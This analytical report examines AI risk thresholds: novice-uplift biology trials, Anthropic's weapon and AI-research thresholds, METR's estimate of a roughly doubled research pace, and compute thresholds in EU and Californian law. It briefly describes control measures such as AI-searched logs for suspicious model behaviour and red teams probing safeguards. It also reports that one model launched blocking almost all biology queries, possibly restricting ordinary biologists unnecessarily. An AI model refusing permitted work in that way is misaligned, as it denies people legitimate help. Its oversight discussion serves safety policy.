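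The other measures lean slightly towards a benefit. The difference in cell culture was statistically significant only among people who attended nearly every session. For 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. To make up for the low success rates, the team later added an analysis of the effect on a typical task, which put the probability of some benefit at about 85%. These models probably helped novices a little, and a very large effect on a typical task is unlikely.

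*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. The study gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. People with access to AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests where that comparison was possible. This study has its own weaknesses, since only ten people did the written and multiple-choice tasks and a few found some of the questions online.

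Both studies used models from the same period, so the difference probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, likewise suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A trigger based on computer tasks would therefore take effect earlier than one based on laboratory results, possibly while the model still gave little practical help. Anthropic's threshold includes making and deploying a weapon, so the laboratory trial is closer to it.

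### Applying the result to later models

The trial's weak result is not good evidence that later models are safe. Some of the obstacles it found were the models' own errors. In the molecular cloning task, for example, they often gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised systems make fewer such errors. If a later model gets these steps right, the success rate could rise sharply, as it can whenever one hard step holds up a longer process.

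People may also get better at using AI. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. In the computer study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best available help. But using AI more may not be enough by itself, since participants in the laboratory trial who used it more did not do better at cell culture.

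A modest gain at each stage could also compound over a longer project. If a model made each of five independent stages 1.42 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be nearly six times as likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues did not find such compounding across the three core tasks, where their estimate for completing all three was 1.32. But their trial split the work into separate exercises, so it is a weak test of whether gains compound in a continuous project.

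In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attempt. The organisers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain alone, and they simplified the cloning task. The trial therefore may not have understated the danger in every way. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

### The "zone of ambiguity"

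In February 2026, Anthropic described its position on biological risks as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that a model's risk was low. But passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high. The company had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

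The trial by Hong and colleagues also lagged behind model releases. It began in June 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before it ended in August. When the results came out in February 2026, Anthropic was releasing Opus 4.6. A company that waited for a laboratory result before adding safeguards would always be acting on information about an older model.

Quick trials avoid the delay but give less information. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, describes a five-hour planning trial held before the company released its Beam model. The trial was small, its result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. It compared Beam with the Chinese model Kimi K3 to see whether Beam would add to the risk from existing models. That comparison is reasonable for a company deciding on a release, but it does not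 show whether Beam is above a threshold set against the tools of 2021 or 2023. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

Anthropic found that its uncertainty justified adding its own safeguards but was a weak argument for action by other companies and governments. This was one reason for the policy rewrite it announced at the same time. The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would provide evidence to persuade others, but a rule-out standard can trigger safeguards without producing that evidence.

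Critics who think the evidence of danger is thin focus on the gap between written answers and laboratory work. Ho and Berg (2025) raised this gap in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, soon after the release of Opus 4. Hong and colleagues cite the essay for the point that biology benchmarks do not measure hands-on skill or whether a plan would work in practice. The trial Hong and colleagues ran supports this criticism, since models that do very well on benchmarks gave novices at most modest help.

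Anthropic had acknowledged this problem in its system card for Claude 4. It was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theoretical knowledge, and some of the experts it surveyed thought people overstate the lack of hands-on skill as a barrier. The laboratory trial also gives that view some support, because more than half of the novices without AI succeeded at cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

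The critics are right that knowledge tests do not show a model to be dangerous, but this objection has limited force against a rule-out standard, which doesn't require such proof. It has more force when the safeguards are burdensome. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. If the model was not dangerous, this restricted ordinary biologists unnecessarily.

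### The dispute over novel weapons

At the higher threshold, critics have mostly complained that the evidence for safety is thin. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made this criticism of the Claude Opus 4.5 system card. To rule out CBRN-4, Anthropic seemed to rely mostly on a written planning trial in which the model came extremely close to the cut-off. Greenblatt agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, but partly for reasons the system card did not establish, such as the assumption that it was a fairly continuous step from earlier models. Greenblatt wanted outside experts to review the tests and reach their own judgment.

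Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) now separates known chemical and biological weapons from novel ones. The threshold for known weapons is close to the old CBRN-3, but covers only weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the scarce expertise needed to develop one at least as harmful as COVID-19, letting a well-funded team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic compares this with a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023.

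This wording is more specific, but the ability it describes is even harder to test. If only a few hundred people have the relevant expertise, testers can't recruit enough of them for a large randomised trial and have to rely on a few experts' judgments of what the model can do.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the first threshold, CB-1, but judged that it had not reached the second, CB-2. The company called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Even the first threshold remained unsettled. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release, Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use the model to develop such weapons. Anthropic had left essentially the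 same question open for Opus 4 in 2025.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the next version, Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that most of the case depended on experts finding that the model lacked good strategic judgment, ideas and technical guidance. These evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few people, the result could depend heavily on who they were and how well they used the model. This seriously weakens the argument that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold, though it doesn't show that the model had crossed it.

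Under the current policy, crossing CB-2 would require Anthropic to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. Anthropic would also have to identify the most worrying threats and share policy recommendations with governments. These steps are much less burdensome than pausing development, so there is a good case for taking them before the evidence is conclusive.

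Anthropic published its latest risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. As Anthropic explained in February, its risk reports assess the models' capabilities together with their safeguards, so a finding of low risk would not show that the models lack the ability. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, noted that the trust overseeing Anthropic could have requested an external review but had not. In its *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI continued its precautionary approach by treating its new models as High for biology.

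The risk report also revealed a gap in the safeguards that Anthropic had activated in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the blocking classifiers did not run on the contractor chats until April 2026. Anthropic had activated the safeguards in response to an uncertain measurement, but for about 11 months it did not apply one of the main ones to everyone who used its models.

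## The dispute over whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic

Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated AI research if AI makes the company's models improve about twice as fast as they used to. To check this, testers have to compare a year of progress with earlier years and work out how much of the difference AI caused. They can't do it by giving a model a set of tasks. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In November, METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. The figures behind these statements differed by much less than their margins of error.

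### How the wording changed

The table shows how the threshold changed, according to Anthropic's log of policy updates and the text of version 3.4.

| Version | In force from | What the AI research threshold described |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating "effective scaling" |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" |
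| 3.1 | April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in aggregate AI capabilities, as opposed to doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubled rate of progress that automation plausibly explains |

Anthropic described the change in version 3.1 as a clarification, but doubling the pace of progress is very different from doubling researchers' productivity. In version 3.4, Anthropic gives an example in which training compute triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling the pace would fit two such years into one, so effective scale would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

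If compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, or 3 × 3 × 3, so they must improve three times as fast as before. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to achieve this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). In her simple model, researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, so the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour. Tripling that pace without extra compute takes nine times as much labour.

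The next table applies this model to Anthropic's example.

| Speed-up in researchers' work | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly gain including compute | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3× | 9× | 1.00 |
| 2× | 4.7× | 14× | 1.21 |
| 4× | 9× | 27× | 1.50 |
| 9× | 27× | 81× | 2.00 |
| 12× | 45× | 135× | 2.23 |

If the threshold in version 3.0 had referred to researchers' productivity, Anthropic would have reached it when overall progress was only about 21% faster. It refers instead to overall progress, so researchers have to work about nine times as fast to reach it. Cotra thinks the speed-up needed today may be nearer tenfold, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. These numbers depend on the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. If experiments are the main bottleneck, researchers would have to speed up even more.

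Version 3.4 sets three conditions on a doubling. The pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest rate it has observed over at least three model generations, "in the absence of significant AI contributions". Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or a general rise in productivity. Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

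The policy also lets Anthropic act before the doubling happens, as long as the company can "observe or expect" it. This guards against measuring the change too late, but the text does not specify how far ahead the company should look or how confident it must be. A company could say it meets the condition whether it expects the doubling next month or in three years.

### How a capability index produces a score

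Comparing the pace of progress across years requires a scale that covers models released years apart. No single benchmark lasts that long, because models saturate it. Anthropic therefore uses AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that combines internal and public benchmarks. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced AECI in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview.

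The index uses item response theory, a method for placing test-takers and test questions on one scale. In its standard form, the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a determines how quickly the score rises with ability. A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known scores. Suppose a is 0.1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. One that is 10 points better scores 73%, and one that is 20 points better scores 88%.

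Models can be placed on the same scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is. Models that have taken only one of the two can then be compared with each other.

The choice of zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, and neither affects a comparison of two years' progress, but the shape of the curve does. If a benchmark score is the share of tasks within a model's ability, how far the model has to improve to gain another ten percentage points depends on how the difficulty of the tasks is distributed. For example, a model's successors might raise the score from 50% to 90% in one year and from 90% to 99% in the next.

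| Assumed distribution of task difficulty | Second year's progress compared with the first |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.23 |
| Normal (the familiar bell curve) | 0.82 |
| Logistic (a bell curve with longer tails) | 1.09 |

The logistic distribution corresponds to the formula above. Under that assumption progress sped up slightly, while under the first it slowed to less than a quarter of its earlier pace, even though the scores are the same in every row. An index based on many benchmarks limits this problem, because harder tests can measure models that score near the maximum on easier ones. But it still requires assuming a distribution of difficulty, and that assumption matters most where many tests are close to saturation.

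The final index scores have a similar problem. Suppose models released a year apart score 100, 110 and 129. Scores rose 10 points in the first year and 19 in the second, a 1.9-fold increase in pace. But if each point above 110 represents only 60% as much improvement as a point below it, the second year's gain is equivalent to 11.4 points, and the pace rose only 1.14-fold. Both scales rank the three models in the same order, so the ranking can't show which scale is right.

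This may be a problem with any scale of general capability. IQ tests rank people, but nobody can show that the difference in intelligence between scores of 85 and 100 is the same as between 115 and 130. Capability indexes have the same limitation, because the distances between scores depend on which model the statisticians chose, and there may be no true unit of capability.

METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, hours of human work, but Fithian (2026) shows in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that equal proportional increases in it are not equally hard to achieve. Fithian reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A rise in the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold.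 Pretraining loss is another possible gauge of pace, but a given fall in loss does not necessarily bring the same gain in ability each time.

Several measures can also agree because they share the same distortion. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four metrics, including its index, time horizons and a set of mathematics tests. This agreement is some reassurance, but people design new benchmarks around what current models can and can't do. If this distorts all of the measures in the same way, their agreement is weaker evidence about the models than it seems.

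Researchers need a scale of ability to judge whether the threshold has been met, even though the threshold can be defined without one. If a model released this year would otherwise have arrived a year later, AI saved the company a year, whatever the model's score. But nobody can observe when the model would otherwise have arrived, so researchers have to estimate the date by extending the earlier trend on some scale. In the invented example, a model scoring 129 would have taken 1.9 years to arrive at the old pace if every point counts equally, and 1.14 years if the later points count for less.

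### A staff survey and a factor just below two

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In an outside review, METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, because the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse and its framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

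METR's more important criticism was that the argument overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it. A company could then cross a threshold for acceleration while its staff truthfully said that the model could not replace them. Based on Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of the model automating any important field. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it had not made public, including internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

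Later surveys drew similar doubts. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to state what its survey measured, or to admit that the answers were mostly impressions. It favored surveying employees known to understand the question in detail, ideally through a third party. In the simple model above, a fourfold speed-up would raise the overall pace by half, so any estimate of that pace depends heavily on whether staff meant that they did four times as much useful research or only felt much faster.

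Output figures are less subjective, but they also have to be interpreted. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The inference assumes that each line of code is as useful and concise as before, and others at METR disagreed with it. Even if the inference is correct, a doubling of output would fall well short of the threshold.

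Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software. Anthropic also thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's later work, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative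 than "less than two".

METR was right about this. On an index that used to rise 10 points a year, 1.97 times the old pace is 19.7 points and double is 20, a difference too small for researchers to measure. In Epoch AI's public data, for example, Gemini 3 Pro scores 154, with an uncertainty range from about 151.5 to 158.4. The public statement accurately reported Anthropic's best guess, but readers could not tell from it whether the factor was 1.97 or 1.2. A factor of 1.97 would be a reason to prepare for the threshold immediately, while 1.2 might leave time to wait.

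### METR's estimate of 1.9

METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. The staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not test those models themselves.

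In its main analysis, METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa explains that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the scale.

When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, or from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling of the pace. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the benchmark results about equally well, and more data of the same kind might not show which was right.

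The estimate also depended on whose models METR included, and it fell to 1.4 with models from all developers. Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations from METR. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first explanation would weaken the case for a doubling, and outsiders can't easily tell which is right.

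Including unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. The released models alone could suggest a single jump, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the unreleased models rule out this explanation. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR more cautiously thought that the unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a one-off jump. To place them on the same timeline as released models, METR used the date on which most Anthropic employees could first use them.

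The measured speedup also depends on the baseline. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so METR compares the recent pace with a period that was already fast. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy referred to progress from 2018 to 2024, most of which came before the April 2024 acceleration. If Anthropic's models had followed the public index, a further 1.9-fold increase in pace would make recent progress about 3.6 times as fast as it was before April 2024. The current policy avoids this by requiring a comparison with the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much.

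The 2024 change also shows why the policy takes causes into account. The pace of progress nearly doubled when developers found a new way to train models, before AI did much of their research. Under a threshold based only on pace, that speedup would have counted as evidence of automation.

METR based its overall judgment on more than the index. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times. It was also unsure how far progress on such tasks carried over to open-ended work, where researchers have to decide which problem is worth pursuing.

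### How much of the speed-up came from AI

The test requires that the pace has doubled and that automation is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part when the pace picked up in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It called this guess substantially uncertain.

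One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the pace of progress. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated, on average, that Anthropic's best internal model had sped up their work about 12-fold. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra notes that the figure is close to the roughly tenfold speed-up that a doubled pace would require, but this is weak support because both numbers are so uncertain.

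The 80% estimate makes the policy's wording hard to apply. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the historical rate. The actual pace would then be twice the historical rate, but only 1.67 times the rate that Anthropic should have expected without AI. The policy requires a doubling compared with both the expected rate and the fastest historical rate. If "in the absence of significant AI contributions" applies to both rates, Anthropic had not yet observed that doubling, even on METR's central figures. If the phrase applies only to the historical rate, Anthropic arguably had.

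Cotra compared the pace with the fastest earlier pace and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. This reading is reasonable and fits the purpose of an early warning. But even if everyone accepted the same measurements, the disagreement would remain until they agreed on what to compare them with.

AI was much further from replacing the whole research staff. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. But researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might do so soon.

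Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. The redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

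The redacted evidence was not necessarily decisive. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. But the public can check the case for a doubling only against the evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, which includes the index with its range of 1.1 to 2.9. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

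Anthropic's reason for the redactions is somewhat persuasive, because publishing a method that doubles the pace of research could bring about the danger that the threshold is meant to warn of. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Any threshold of this kind would have the same problem, since the best evidence that AI is speeding up research is often a description of how it does so.

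### From "may imminently meet" to met

On 5 November, METR also published its review of the August risk report. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a weaker claim than Cotra's, which relied on evidence up to October. Neither METR nor Anthropic could identify a date on which the pace doubled.

Researchers may never be able to confirm a doubling as it happens. Pace is a change over time, so they need several models to tell a new trend from one unusually good model. Anthropic's policy calls for at least three model generations in the historical comparison for much the same reason. By the time the evidence is strong enough to establish a doubling, the company will already have been moving at the new pace for months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace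 from rising further over the next year.

Forecasts had not been reliable enough to fill this gap. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report.

In early November, Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. It therefore did not need to show that 1.97 was really 2, or that the true figure was above METR's 1.9.

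This was a sensible use of the policy. The central estimates were near the threshold of 2, some plausible estimates were well above it, and the pace seemed likely to rise. Waiting for a measurement clearly above 2 would have meant waiting for the acceleration to happen, and the threshold was supposed to provide warning before it did.

But the same evidence would have supported this decision earlier. Anthropic had called a factor above 2 plausible in its private August report, and the test already took the company's expectations into account. The public record does not show what changed in those expectations between August and November, so outsiders can't tell whether new evidence persuaded the company or it applied the test differently. Nearly four months passed between 15 July and the announcement, enough time at the doubled pace for almost eight months of progress at the old one.

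### What Anthropic had to do

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop training or releasing models. Since version 3.1, the policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but the AI research threshold does not require it. Anthropic lists these measures as its own plan at the threshold:

- ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers
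- complete logs of all critical AI development work, which AI systems search for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or models, and training that conflicts with the company's published principles
- systematic checks of Claude's behaviour, including attempts to understand its internal workings and tests of whether the company's own audits would find a problem
- an internal team that finds ways around its safeguards better than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes together
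- public risk reports on this work, reviewed by at least one qualified and disinterested outside party

These measures are substantial, but some had begun before the company met the threshold. For example, the company had launched the security research projects by April 2026, and METR had already reviewed Anthropic's February report. A dispute over whether the factor was 1.9 or 2.1 therefore affected Anthropic's safeguards less than the threshold's importance might suggest. It mattered more for whether governments and other developers got a clear warning.

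The policy's recommendations for the whole industry are much stricter. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states could not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely by using or stealing its models. This would probably require security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The developer should also show that malicious insiders, even a chief executive, could not get much help from its models in causing a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic commits to following these recommendations only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

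## Training compute and pretraining loss as substitute triggers

Researchers could not tell whether Anthropic's pace had risen by a factor of 1.9 or 2, but anyone with the company's records could count the operations used to train a model. A rule based on that count avoids arguments about metrics, leaked test questions and weak elicitation. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have used such compute thresholds to decide which models and companies their rules cover.

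A developer can also work out training compute before training starts, whereas a test of dangerous abilities needs a model to test. For example, 25,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second together perform 10^19 a second, so they would reach 10^25 operations in about 12 days and 10^26 in about 116.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) gives two further reasons why compute suited regulators. Large training runs need scarce chips and energy, so governments can see which companies are scaling up. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, also let governments roughly predict how big an advance the next model will be.

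### The numbers in European and Californian law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, gives this status to models with "high impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission also uses a much lower threshold, 10^23 training operations, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

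A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of learning that it will. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If the arguments are not sufficiently substantiated, the Commission rejects them and the model remains classified as having systemic risk. Training compute therefore determines which providers must meet this rule-out standard.

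The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The criteria in *Annex XIII*, reproduced by Prighter, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the kinds of input and output. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, from the Act's preamble, also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

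The EU revised the Act in 2026 without changing the 10^25 figure. The European Parliament adopted the revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June (Raposo, 2026, *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*). The Commission's edition of the Act marks the passages that the omnibus changed, and as of 27 July it marks no changes to Articles 51 and 52.

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. On 5 December 2026, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, still gave that figure for both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

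A company becomes a "frontier developer" under SB 53 once it begins training a frontier model. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Most of the duties the law places on these companies concern only models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Duty in SB 53 as enacted | Who owes it | What it applies to |
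|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report at release | All frontier developers | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
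| Refrain from retaliating against safety staff who report catastrophic dangers | All frontier developers | The developer's activities |

Suppose a company trains one model with 2 × 10^26 operations and later a better one with 9 × 10^25. The first model makes the company a frontier developer, and it remains one. But it doesn't have to publish a transparency report for the better model or cover that model in its required framework. A new company that had trained only the second model would have no obligations under the Act.

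Even the compute total depends on what is counted. The EU's recital includes computation used to generate synthetic training data. California's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data. If a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations to generate synthetic text with an older model and 8 × 10^25 to train the new one, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 by the EU's method but only 8 × 10^25 on a literal reading of California's definition, which puts the model below California's threshold.

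### How compute drifts away from ability

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations would take about 2.8 × 10^24 two years later, well below both the European and Californian thresholds.

The next table compares this with the two rates from Anthropic's example of effective scaling, which were threefold in a normal year and 27-fold in a year at double the overall pace.

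| Yearly gain in efficiency | Fall in compute over two years | Compute then needed for an ability that took 10^26 | Time until the ability takes only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6× | 36× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 27× | 729× | 1.4 × 10^23 | 8 months |

In the last row, the model would barely pass the EU's test for being general-purpose. That row is hypothetical and assumes a sustained pace that nobody has measured. The other two rows are averages, and efficiency may improve faster for some abilities than for others. A company's rivals may not know its best methods, so the compute they need falls later. But even at the slowest rate, the compute needed for a given capability falls almost tenfold in two years, so a model at a fixed compute threshold becomes more capable over time.

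On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many had used considerably fewer. Some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier. Kaplan explained that better algorithms had become the main source of capability growth. A developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on a single model, though it would still need a great deal of compute for experiments.

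According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the total apparently includes reinforcement learning and other post-training. So the models did not stay under 10^26 merely because Anthropic left out those stages.

Anthropic did not name the models. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10^26 operations, and guessed that those below 10^26 included several versions of Opus. Nesov had earlier estimated that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26. Compute is hard to dispute only for people who can see the records, and a careful outsider's estimate can be wrong by enough to misjudge whether the law covers a model.

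"Most" also implies that at least one Claude model used 10^26 operations or more, so Anthropic is very probably still a frontier developer in California. But SB 53 would not require transparency reports for models trained with less compute than that, however capable they are. This gap matters more for companies that do only what the law requires than for Anthropic, which publishes system cards for its models anyway and sets thresholds by capability in its own policy.

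One remedy is to attach more duties to the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends auditing a company's practices as a whole, partly because a model can cause harm without being released. Under such a rule, one large training run would bring all of a company's models under review. The rule would still miss a company that had never done a large training run.

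Another remedy is to lower the compute threshold from 10^26 operations. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, so the disclosure supports a change the company already wanted. A tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. It would also cover a larger number of harmless models, because a developer using older methods can spend 10^25 operations on a fairly weak one.

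The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities makes it harder to say whether the 10^25 threshold should rise or fall. The recital defines them as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. By that standard, the threshold should rise if leading developers train with more compute, because a model at 10^25 falls further behind theirs. But if the concern is a fixed danger, such as help with a known weapon, the threshold should fall as better algorithms bring that danger within reach of smaller models. Lawmakers have to decide whether the threshold is meant to track the most advanced models or a fixed danger before they can tell whether it is out of date.

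### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

If developers get more from each operation, a regulator could measure the results of training instead of the number of operations. Pretraining loss partly does this, since it reflects better algorithms and data as well as more compute. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that this is the average loss per token over a text, calculated with natural logarithms.

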